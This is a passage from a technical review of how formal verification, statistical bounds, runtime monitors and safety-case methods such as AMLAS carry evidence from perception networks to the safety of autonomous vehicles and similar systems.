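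A 2021 preprint by Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, supports this explanation. They tried three definitions of the deviation, and the poor cells moved to wherever the chosen definition gave a value near zero. The crop robot, which has 22.8 centimetres of room on each side, showed the same pattern in simulated corn and tobacco fields. A low share in a cell can therefore reflect the choice of safety condition as well as poor perception.

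### Worst-case and statistical bounds

A worst-case bound on the perception error would fully prove that the contract holds. According to Astorga and colleagues, nobody can prove such a bound for a real camera, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true position. A verifier can prove one for the images of a camera model, but the result depends on that model. Most engineers therefore estimate the error from labelled images. For example, in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned to compute a set that contains the true value with high probability, and used it to control a quadcopter.

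Conformal prediction, the method that sets margins around detection boxes, can also produce an error bound for the controller. With 999 calibration images, engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the bound. The error on a new image from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. But at 30 frames a second, a 1% rate means a violation every 3.3 seconds on average, and the controller's proof assumes there are none.

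An hour of driving contains 108,000 frames. Engineers could limit the chance of any violation in that hour to 1% by allowing each frame a failure probability of about one in 11 million, but this would require about 11 million calibration images. Treating each drive as one sample is more practical. If engineers record the largest error in each of 99 one-hour drives and take the largest of these as ē, a new drive stays within the bound with 99% probability, however strongly neighbouring frames depend on each other. The new drive must still come from the same distribution as the other 99, and the resulting ē may be too large for the controller.

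Hsieh and colleagues instead fix the permitted estimates and measure the share of images for which the network stays within them. With 300 images in a cell, they can be 90% confident that the true share is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so the bound could be false for about 16 of 160 cells. They warn against reading the share as the probability that the system is safe. It is measured on positions and conditions drawn uniformly in a simulator, with three types of road and two kinds of lighting, and real driving has a different mix.

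### Which conditions the samples represent

Watson and colleagues show how much the mix of test photographs matters. They split the test photographs for TaxiNet, the taxiway network that Păsăreanu and colleagues had analysed, into bright and dark ones. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright photographs and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that an aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far within two periods of 20 steps each, given at least a 90% probability that it started centred and straight.

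| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Photographs pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the photographs amounts to choosing the lighting at random for each frame. The result is ten times the correct figure for a bright taxiway and just over half the correct figure for a dark one. In a second case study, a simulated racing car with lidar had a failure probability of up to 6.9% on a track with four right turns and up to 33.8% on a track with four left turns.

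Watson and colleagues also derive a limit on the failure probability when conditions change unpredictably. If every period adds a failure probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft's likely positions within the range assumed at the start, then k periods have a failure probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They prove that this condition holds with ε = 0.306 for any mix of bright and dark periods, so the limit is 67% after three periods. They advise against taking the absolute figures literally, because the model of the aircraft is coarse. Unlike a contract, which gives no result if perception does not meet it, their method gives a risk even when perception often makes unacceptable errors.

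Contracts can also help engineers decide where to allow a system to operate. In a 2025 paper on automated landing, Li, Ji and colleagues use them to find the range of environmental conditions in which the aircraft remains stable.

### When the controller changes the images

A controller's commands determine where the vehicle goes and therefore which images the network receives. Suppose engineers measure the perception error while a careful human driver keeps the car within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. The statistical bound then holds for images from that part of the lane. If the automated controller lets the car drift to 0.4 metres, the network receives images that the sample did not cover, and a larger error on those images may push the car further from the centre.

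Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, may provide evidence of this effect. They trained a second network to list the true states that could have produced an estimate, and made the controller act on the riskiest of them. For instance, if the car ahead could be anywhere between 14 and 22 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were at 14. This is safe if the list always includes the true state. The training data came from three hours of simulated driving with a safe controller, and on test data the list included the true state 91.2% of the time.

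They then tested three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, making 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the camera's estimates, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of these safe and added 2.8% to the driving time on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to true states missing from the list.

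The correction worked in all 15 rain and fog scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the network, roads and weather were the same. A likely reason is that each controller takes the car through different states, some of them rare in the training data. The controllers may also differ in how much error they tolerate, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

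Engineers can reduce this problem by sampling evenly across all the states the contract covers, as Hsieh and colleagues did. The estimate for a cell then stays valid even if the controller visits that cell more often, as long as the images within the cell remain representative. Alternatively, engineers can collect new data after every change to the controller. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from samples, proves a guarantee, and then, as a separate task, validates the guarantee for the setting where the system will operate.

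### Why a robustness certificate is not enough

Suppose a verifier proves that the lane-keeping network's estimate changes by at most 0.05 metres anywhere in a norm ball around one photograph. If the estimate for that photograph is off by 0.6 metres, it is off by nearly the same amount throughout the ball, so the network violates the 0.3-metre contract even though the certificate is correct.

A network that always outputs an offset of zero is perfectly robust, but it violates the contract whenever the car is more than 0.3 metres from the centre, and the controller never steers the car back.

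To use certificates for a contract, engineers would have to add the measured error at each reference photograph to the certified limit on how much the estimate can change within the norm ball around it. If the error is 0.1 metres and the limit is 0.05 metres, the estimate stays within 0.15 metres of the reference photograph's true offset. If other images in the ball come from slightly different positions, engineers must add that difference too. The balls would also have to contain every image that the camera can record in the states covered by the contract. Norm balls around photographs contain far fewer images than that.

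Certificates may still be useful while the vehicle is driving. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a local robustness check could be used to reject unreliable images, on the hypothesis that the network is more accurate where the check passes. A failed check would then be a statistical warning sign, and engineers would have to measure how well it predicts errors.

### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

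A monitor can check an estimate's age and detect dropped frames from timestamps. Checking the perception error is harder, because the contract compares the estimate with the true position, which the vehicle does not know on the road. Astorga and colleagues therefore propose monitoring in places with extra position sensors. This can reveal errors that checking whether the car stayed in its lane would miss. An error that does no harm on a dry road may still violate the contract, which also covers other speeds and wet roads.

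On an ordinary road, a monitor can compare independent position estimates from the camera and a second sensor. If both are within 0.3 metres of the true position, they differ by at most 0.6 metres. A larger difference proves that at least one has violated its bound. But if the camera is wrong by 0.8 metres and the other sensor by 0.3 metres in the same direction, they differ by only 0.5 metres and the monitor raises no alarm.

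Other monitors look inside the network for signs of error. The runtime check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet uses rules to detect neuron values that tend to accompany large errors. They published counts of how it treated the 11,108 photographs.

| Heading class | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,935 | 840 |
| Wrong | 2,190 | 1,143 |

The check missed 66% of the wrong headings and rejected 11% of the right ones. These figures are a rough guide to its quality, because the team designed it to detect errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, while each heading class is about 23 degrees wide. A rejected photograph with the right class may still have had an error that large, and a tiny error near a class boundary can produce the wrong class.

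After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and in the published model it stops after ten rejections in a row. If each picture has an independent 17.9% chance of being rejected, this happens about three times in 100 million. But rejections in poor light are probably correlated, as missed detections are, so the system could stop far more often than the model predicts.

An alarm must also leave enough time to act. In the example of the car that drifts at 2 degrees, a monitor that waits for five bad frames takes up 0.17 of the available 0.41 seconds. The remaining quarter of a second may be enough for an automatic fallback that uses another sensor, but it is too short for a human driver to take over.

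## How safety cases carry evidence from the network to the system

A contract connects perception to control, but a manufacturer also needs evidence about the camera, the compiled network, the tracker and the brakes. Different teams usually produce this evidence, and the safety case brings it together. For machine-learning components, engineers can follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York. Engineers can use a formal proof as evidence in AMLAS, but the claims around the proof need separate evidence.

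### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adopt a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It has four kinds of parts:

- A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs in fog".
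- An argument explains why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.
- Evidence, such as a test report or a proof, supports the smallest claims.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support.

Suppose an engineer claims that a detector works with the car's camera and presents good results on 10,000 photographs. The results support the claim only if these photographs resemble the ones the car will take. If they come from a different camera, the claim could be false even if the results are correct.

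Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A diamond under a claim means the claim still needs support. An argument pattern is a tree with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, warns that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

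### From a hazard to a test

AMLAS provides a pattern for each stage. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a road-sign detector.

| Stage | Task | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable properties of the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in listed ranges of rain, fog, light, glare, obstruction and damage |
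| 3. Data | Collect suitable images | Images for every viable combination of these conditions |
| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | A YOLO detector that starts from the weights of a truck's network |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on unseen data or prove properties of it | Find the density of fog at which precision falls below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | Show that the requirements still hold in the target system | Repeat the verification on the car's computer |

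The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, enters the junction at speed and hits someone. Engineers first decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. If the car passes 500 signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one, it may miss 0.2% of signs. From the frame rate and the decision software, the engineers work out how often the detector must succeed in single frames. The car's speed and brakes determine how far away it must detect the sign. These calculations give the stage 1 requirement in the table. Two related requirements limit false detections to 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

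Converting a limit on missed signs into a limit on missed frames is risky because errors cluster, as described in the section on tracking. A detector that finds the same 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth can meet the 95% requirement, but the car still misses 5% of signs.

Meeting the stage 2 requirement also doesn't guarantee that a detector meets the 95% requirement from stage 1. A detector that finds 90% of signs, always misses the other 10% and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes stage 2 but fails stage 1. Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to justify the threshold by showing that boxes too inaccurate for the precision requirement also violate the 1.2-metre limit. Engineers would instead have to show the converse, that a detector which violates the limit always fails the precision requirement.

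### Where a formal proof enters

In stage 5, engineers who are independent of the development team test or formally verify every requirement on the model. A formal proof supports the claim that AMLAS labels G5.4: formal verification demonstrates that the model has the specified properties. Three further steps connect this claim to the integrated component:

1. The properties capture the intent of the safety requirement (justification J5.2).
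2. The formal model represents the trained model and its operating environment well enough (claim G5.8).
3. The safety requirements still hold after integration (stage 6).

Hawkins and colleagues require support for G5.8 but leave engineers to develop that part of the argument. They do the same with G5.6, the claim that the test platform represents the operational one. Many of the problems in the earlier sections, from camera models to rounding, fall under these two claims.

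G5.8 compares the verifier's network f with the trained model. The compiled program r, which runs in the car, first enters the argument in stage 6. An engineer needs to support both steps to connect f with r.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and one of its examples shows how easily J5.2 can fail. A simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal with a probability of at least 60% and collide with a probability of at most 10%. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and arrival as state 3, but its printed formulas require state 2 with a probability of at least 60% and state 3 with a probability of at most 10%. A vehicle that usually crashes would therefore satisfy them. The reported results fit the intended properties, so this is probably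 a misprint. A verifier could check either version, and only a person who compares the formulas with the requirements would notice the error.

Hawkins and colleagues also doubt that norm balls are useful. They think users learn little about a network's behaviour in rain from a proof that it tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06 around one image. Paterson and colleagues therefore suggest DeepCert, a method that describes fog with a single number, ε. In their illustrative plot, the detector meets the precision requirement up to ε = 0.5. To use this result, engineers would have to show that ε stays below 0.5 in any fog in which the car may drive, so they would need to measure how ε relates to visibility on the road.

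### Stage 6 in the 2021 guidance

Stage 6 has six inputs, which are the system safety requirements, a description of the system, a description of its environment, the model, a set of operational scenarios and the argument pattern. It has three activities.

In activity 15, engineers install the model on its intended hardware and connect it to the sensors and the rest of the software. They check that the hardware is fast enough and that input data arrives without too much delay. They also identify the model's assumptions and monitor whether these hold in operation. For example, if the detector is approved only for daylight, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

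The engineers also predict wrong inputs and outputs, record them in an "erroneous behaviour log" and design the system to tolerate them. In one example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames, and the system accepts the majority result from several frames. If errors are independent, the majority of five frames is right 94% of the time, but correlated errors reduce this benefit.

Activity 16 tests the integrated system in operational scenarios, such as crossing a roundabout or stopping at a red light. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using the actual system wherever possible, or at least its real hardware with simulated surroundings. Engineers who rely on simulation must show that the simulator represents the real environment. They can also run the new system in the real environment while an established one stays in control. In a control loop, the longest running time must stay within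 its limit in every scenario.

In Activity 17, engineers turn the test results into an argument that the component still meets its safety requirements in the target system. The argument has two branches. The integration branch rests on the test results and, if engineers used a simulator, on evidence that it was realistic. The operation branch rests on claims that the system detects dangerous errors and responds acceptably, and that its observed behaviour remains safe. The guidance refers engineers to other material for the last claim. The stage produces the erroneous behaviour log, the test results and the completed argument.

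### What changed in 2025

The journal version rebuilds stage 6 around the differences between development and deployment.

| | 2021 guidance | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Integrate the model, test it, write the argument | Record deployment assumptions, validate the platform, test the integration, write the argument |
| Main records | Erroneous behaviour log, test results | Deployment assumptions log, platform validation report, test plan and results |
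| Main claims | The integrated system passes its scenarios, tolerates errors and stays safe in use | Differences in hardware or software do no harm, integration tests pass and are sufficient, and engineers manage violated assumptions throughout the system's life |

The new assumptions log covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the expected inputs. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer matches the one in the log, but it needs TensorFlow Lite instead of TensorFlow. Converting the network quantizes its weights, so engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

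This is a clear improvement because engineers now have to explicitly address the difference between the trained model and r. Repeating the tests would reveal a loss of average precision, but average scores can hide changed decisions, as the earlier conversion tests showed. And engineers cannot repeat a formal proof by running the network on a chip. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that r and f agree throughout the proved set.

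But the new version covers less of the whole system. Its pattern no longer has separate claims about how realistic the simulator is or how well the system tolerates wrong outputs, and Paterson and colleagues place system-level testing outside AMLAS. They tell engineers to combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole system, such as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which reached version 1.1 in July 2026.

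### The stop sign as a short argument

The car from the first section brakes comfortably if its tracker accepts the sign at least 39 metres before the line, which takes six consecutive detections. The component's main claim could therefore be:

*On every approach at up to 50 km/h in permitted conditions, the tracker receives a correctly placed stop-sign box in six consecutive frames before the 39-metre mark.*

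The steps with an asterisk need evidence other than the robustness proof.

| Step | Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world inputs* | All six images lie in sets that the proof covers | A camera model with measured parameters and a bound on its error |
| Preprocessing* | The car's software produces the same arrays as the verifier's | A bit-exact comparison on stored raw frames |
| Theoretical network | Throughout these sets, f outputs a correctly placed stop-sign box with a confidence above 0.501 | The formal proof |
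| Deployed network* | r's confidence differs from f's by at most 0.001, and its box stays correctly placed | A guaranteed bound for every input in the sets |
| Post-processing* | NMS keeps this box or another correctly placed one | An analysis of all the boxes that r can output in these sets |
| Timing* | Every result reaches the tracker on time, with no dropped frames | A limit on the running time, confirmed by tests on the car's computer |

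The proof from the first section is too weak to support even the claim about the theoretical network, because it covers only one photograph and does not restrict the position of the box.

Timing can invalidate the argument even if every score is right. If an overloaded computer processes only every second frame, six detections take about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, and the car covers 5.6 metres instead of 2.8. Each tenth of a second beyond the delay already allowed for software and brakes moves the stopping point 1.4 metres closer to the junction.

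The main claim is only as certain as all six steps together. If the evidence for each of the five marked steps leaves a 5% chance that the step is false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 25%. The system's safety case must also extend the argument to the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

### Integration evidence in four applied cases

The object detector in the journal version is a worked example. Paterson and colleagues describe the integration tests its engineers would run but report no results.

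The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a longer version, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The use case adds a data set of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 types of sign. The six conditions from stage 2 have 1,728 possible combinations. If all were viable, there would be about 74,000 pairs of sign type and combination, with fewer than one image per pair on average. The developers use synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images with heavy rain.

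The car's camera is different from the one that took these images, but Hawkins accepts the images because the cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. The phone experiments in the section on preprocessing suggest that these similarities are not enough, because differences in image processing can also change a network's answers. The example offers no evidence about r. It ends with component verification, before integration, and assumes that engineers deal with faults in the execution platform elsewhere.

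SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, offers the most integration evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) makes its software and complete AMLAS safety case public. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images unlike the training data, and rules check that the result is physically plausible. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force. The system is deliberately limited to simple conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

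One of SMIRK's requirements handles clustered errors better than the stop-sign example. It requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. Borg and colleagues also found that a detection error is not always a system error. Their tests count a box as false if its IoU with the true box is below 0.5, even if it contains part of a real pedestrian and braking would be right.

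The integration tests use 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with objects such as cones, for which the car must not brake. Each scenario runs once as written and once with random changes of up to 10% to its numerical values. The tests run the complete chain from simulated sensors to brakes, so they cover post-processing and timing as well as the network. The software records when braking starts, how close the car comes to the pedestrian and the speed of any collision.

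The same simulator produces SMIRK's training and test images, so the tests do not cover real-world inputs or check whether their preprocessing matches that used in training. The safety case contains no formal proof, and the tests do not run on a car's embedded computer. Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The reinforcement-learning case never reached integration. The vehicle has simulated range sensors instead of a camera, and it may spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it reached its goal 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in those zones, so Imrie and colleagues considered the requirements met. That judgment was generous, because the margin of error on the 60.8% is about four percentage points and an average of 15.5 does not rule out missions with more than 20. In 250 trials that started close to an obstacle,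 the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average rose to 23.5 steps. The team concluded that the developers should return to stage 3. The independent tests therefore served the purpose of stage 5 by stopping a component that had passed its developers' own tests. Stage 6 is only described, and tests on a physical robot are future work.

### Separating the model from its implementation

ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes the AI model, the component that contains it, the AI system and the surrounding vehicle system. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to identify the differences between the development environment and the target execution environment, and to evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements. They must then test the components alone and after integration, and confirm that the safety requirements are met in the surrounding system. For random hardware faults and conventional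 systematic faults, developers must follow the older ISO 26262. Quantization is not a fault in this sense, because the software is meant to round the weights, so developers have to cover it when they evaluate the differences between the two environments.

Under the draft aviation guidance ED-324, the goal is for the aircraft's program to reproduce the trained network's behaviour exactly. If the program matches the network's description exactly, and the verifier analyses the same description with the same arithmetic, a proof about the network also applies to the program without further tests of the network. ISO/PAS 8800 permits differences that do not endanger the safety requirements. This suits cars with specialised chips, but the developers must then show separately that each proof still holds despite those differences.

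### Can a complete pattern leave the gap open?

Critics can object that engineers can fill in every box of a pattern without closing the gap between f and the car. For G5.8, an engineer could write that the formal model is the exported ONNX graph of the trained network and attach the export log. For stage 6, they could attach test results showing the same average precision on the car's computer. Both documents would be accurate, but neither would show that a robustness proof still holds for the 8-bit program.

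Software could make this easier. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page for *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype tool that creates the safety case automatically as users add documents and shows how much work remains. The display can confirm that a document is there, but a person has to judge whether it supports the claim.

Defenders of patterns can reply that patterns make missing evidence visible. Without G5.8, a proof report might go straight into the safety case as evidence of "robustness", and nobody would have to ask which network it concerns. G5.8 lets a reviewer ask for evidence of which network the proof covers and reject an export log.

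SMIRK supports this reply only in part. Borg and colleagues state that their 25 pedestrian scenarios cover every pair of test values, but that is impossible because six types of pedestrian and five walking directions already form 30 pairs. Only one scenario has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car, and that pedestrian is an adult, so no test has a child doing so. The team published the list of scenarios, so anyone can find this omission. But the project's two formal inspections covered the requirements and the data, not the test scenarios, and the claim of full coverage remained in the paper.

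The reply is weakest for assumptions that nobody has written down. In the 2025 pattern, engineers compare the deployed hardware and software with what they assumed during development. If the log has no entry for the resizing library, they will not count a change of library as a difference. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) also identifies gaps that engineers must close before AI-based autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones, and proposes extensions to current assurance methods.

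The patterns are therefore useful as lists of questions, but a completed pattern is weak evidence that the answers are right. Engineers could make the lists more reliable by going through the pipeline stage by stage and recording, for each assumption, a test that could refute it. For the resizing library, they could repeat the bit-exact comparison after every software update.

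## Does verifying the component make the system safer?

A robustness proof takes time that engineers could spend on a second sensor, more test drives or a simple backup system. Critics argue that these alternatives improve safety more. Defenders answer that a proof can rule out failures that testing would never find. Leading authors on both sides still recommend a similar safeguard, which is a simple, trustworthy program that can overrule the network.

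### Subtle attacks and fallen signs

Researchers often justify work on robustness by describing an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that nobody notices. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found no compelling example. An attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind and others were never put up where they should have been.

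Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a more robust classifier is desirable if it does worse on ordinary signs. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary detector misses the sign on 1% of approaches and a robust one on 1.5%, and that someone has subtly altered one sign in 100,000. In a million approaches, the robust detector prevents at most 10 misses caused by tampering and adds about 5,000 ordinary ones. A real example of this conflict is the emergency-braking benchmark, where the distance network that was easier to verify had more than twice the average error of the original type.

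This is a strong argument against norm balls as a model of attackers, but it does not apply to all verification. Gilmer and colleagues limit their criticism to defences motivated by security and accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. A proof for a range of camera positions or light levels covers changes that happen without an attacker.

One of their criticisms is an argument for proofs. They cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported, and they warn that a network looks safer than it is when an attack fails to find the worst perturbation. A better attack cannot overturn a sound proof about the deployed network, though the proof may still cover the wrong hazard.

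### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

A system can avoid an accident despite frequent component errors, or crash because of errors that do not look unusual. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the car stopped at every sign even when an attack hid the sign in most frames. In those by Sadeghi and colleagues, a car crashed after one missed detection and some small position errors. Under a statistical model of the detector, such crash-causing errors were more plausible than about 95% of the errors in real recordings.

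The danger of a miss depends heavily on where the object is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate each miss by the braking it would demand. If a car at speed v reacts after t seconds to a stationary object at distance R, it has to brake at

a = v²/(2(R − vt)).

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.1 m/s² to stop before an object 50 metres away, and at 6.1 m/s² for one 20 metres away. At 10 metres it would need 16.5 m/s², which is more than the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking.

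Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of perception errors in two large collections of driving recordings fell below their thresholds for criticality. One detector missed a car ahead for about 16 seconds, yet avoiding that car would have required an acceleration of no more than 2.4 m/s². The percentages depend on the thresholds, and the researchers say their measures cannot replace closed-loop tests. Still, a proof that rules out errors without regard to where they occur would mostly rule out harmless ones.

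If most errors are harmless, average accuracy should predict collisions only moderately well. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this. In the group's earlier simulations, mean average precision had a correlation of 0.70 in magnitude with the collision rate, so it accounted for about half of the variation in collision rate between detectors. The best metric they tested had a correlation of 0.93. It also checks whether each box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether it places the object too far away.

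Liao and colleagues use a similar idea in training, where a modified IoU gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the self-driving car. When they trained SparseDrive, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path, in this way, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. If another car is 4 metres long and its rear is 8 metres ahead, a box 1 metre too near and a box 1 metre too far both have an ordinary IoU of 0.60. A simple version of the weighting gives about 0.63 for the near box and 0.57 for the far one. A verifier that proves a minimum ordinary IoU treats the two boxes alike, although only the far one makes the self-driving car brake late.

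Other failures have nothing to do with perception. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners perfect information about the objects around a simulated car. One planner completed 89.7% of the 16-second drives without causing a collision, breaking a rule, leaving the road or stalling, and the other completed 56.8%. The remaining drives failed despite perfect perception, so no proof about a detector would have prevented those failures. Some of them may be artifacts of the simulation, because the other road users followed recorded paths and did not react to the car. Better detections helped the stronger planner with all three detectors tested, mainly by preventing collisions, and helped the weaker planner with two.

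System behaviour can also change when the detector stays the same. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared several perception systems that used the same camera and YOLOv8s detector but differed in where they ran the detector. The tests covered 155 simulated routes, with three traffic patterns per route. The system that ran the detector where hypothetical objects would matter to the planner missed the fewest necessary braking episodes and had the fewest episodes of unnecessary hard braking. The experiment measured braking behaviour rather than driving safety, but no one could have predicted the difference from a proof about the shared detector.

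These studies all measure accuracy or behaviour, not proved robustness. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a system with a verified detector to an otherwise similar system without one. Claims about whether robustness proofs prevent accidents therefore rest on reasoning and indirect evidence.

### Guarding the network

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that robustness is not what they really care about, and that guaranteed robustness has not scaled to the object detectors in cars. Their position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), recommends pursuing "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". It advises engineers to treat the network as an untrusted black box, have a guard check it while the system runs, and use several layers of protection so that no single failure can cause an accident.

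Testing alone cannot replace this. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the most critical systems would need about 10^9 hours of testing, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night 114 years. But if engineers already have good reason to believe that a system contains no faults, failure-free testing is worth about ten times as much.

Prior confidence that a system has no faults makes it much easier to predict that the system will keep working. Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure. If engineers know nothing else about it, it might still fail once every n hours on average, because a system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of running for n hours without failing. A system with that rate would almost certainly fail during the next 10n hours. But if the engineers were 90% sure before the test that the system had no faults, the chance that it survives the next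 10n hours is at least 92.7%, whatever its constant failure rate would be if it did have faults.

Nobody can be 90% sure that a large detector never makes a dangerous error, and a proof about a few norm balls hardly changes that. A formal proof can justify that much confidence in a guard of a few hundred lines of code. The argument therefore supports verifying the guard rather than the network.

The weakness of using a guard is that it needs information about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may itself contain a network. If the main detector misses one object in 1,000 and the guard independently misses one in 100, both miss one in 100,000. If the guard misses half of the objects that the main detector misses, because both perform poorly in fog, both miss one in 2,000. Engineers who use such a guard therefore still need evidence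 about perception, including evidence that the two networks fail in different situations.

### What defenders expect from component proofs

The strongest argument for verification is that a proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. A proof's value depends on which inputs it covers, so defenders of verification also want properties that connect to the rest of the system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the hope that engineers could build AI systems from separate components and combine the guarantees for each into a guarantee for the whole. As a sign of progress, it cites seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers have checked mathematically against a formal specification.

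In the 2017 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write that formally specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary". They recommend that engineers instead specify what the whole system must do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object. That is far easier to write down than a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. They also note that theories for combining guarantees existed for digital circuits and embedded systems, but not yet for systems with AI. The perception contracts described earlier have since filled part of this gap.

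Seshia and colleagues still see a use for component specifications in testing, even if they are only approximately right. Engineers can search for violations before a complete vehicle exists and retrain the network on the examples they find. Vassilev and colleagues likewise hold that validating the whole system begins with its components. When a complete car fails a test, engineers must first find out which part caused the failure, whereas a counterexample for a detector already identifies the detector as the faulty part.

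Critics can object that a counterexample from a norm ball may be a noise pattern that no camera records, so engineers could waste months on faults that do not matter. Seshia and colleagues already ask for test inputs that look realistic. They also describe tools that search for network errors that make the whole system violate a requirement. A fault found this way is much harder to dismiss, but the search proves nothing about the inputs it did not try.

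For driving, they think it will be difficult, if not impossible, to design many AI systems to be correct from the outset. They recommend checks at run time and a design called Simplex, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple, verified backup. Simplex is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's guard. How much effort to spend on the network inside the guard remains in dispute.

### Choosing a property for a wildfire detector

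The veriFIRE project shows how a property can change when researchers work with the engineers who build the system. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes a wildfire detector that Elbit Systems was considering for drones and larger aircraft. Infrared sensors record a stream of images. One network picks out suspicious spots, and another gives each spot a score N. If N exceeds a threshold, the system reports a fire.

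Potential customers had little interest in local robustness. They wanted to be certain that if the system detects a small fire in some scene, it also detects a stronger fire there. The team turned this wish into a property called local consistency. For a series of background images b and a fire signal s, it requires

N(b + ε₁s) ≥ N(b + ε₂s) whenever ε₁ ≥ ε₂.

Here ε is the strength of the fire, not the radius of a norm ball. Adding the signal to the background is a good approximation for a young fire, which is smaller than one pixel. Global consistency requires the same for every fire and every background, and is much harder to prove.

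Local consistency should be easier to check than robustness in a norm ball, because only one number varies. The network ends with a sigmoid, which always rises and so preserves the order of scores. If the earlier layers are piecewise linear, the score before the sigmoid changes along straight segments as the fire grows, and the verifier only has to confirm that no segment slopes downwards.

Like robustness, consistency does not require correct answers, so it is useful only when combined with a test. If the network detects a weak fire in one test, a proof of local consistency shows that it will also detect every stronger fire of the same kind against the same background, as long as the approximation holds.

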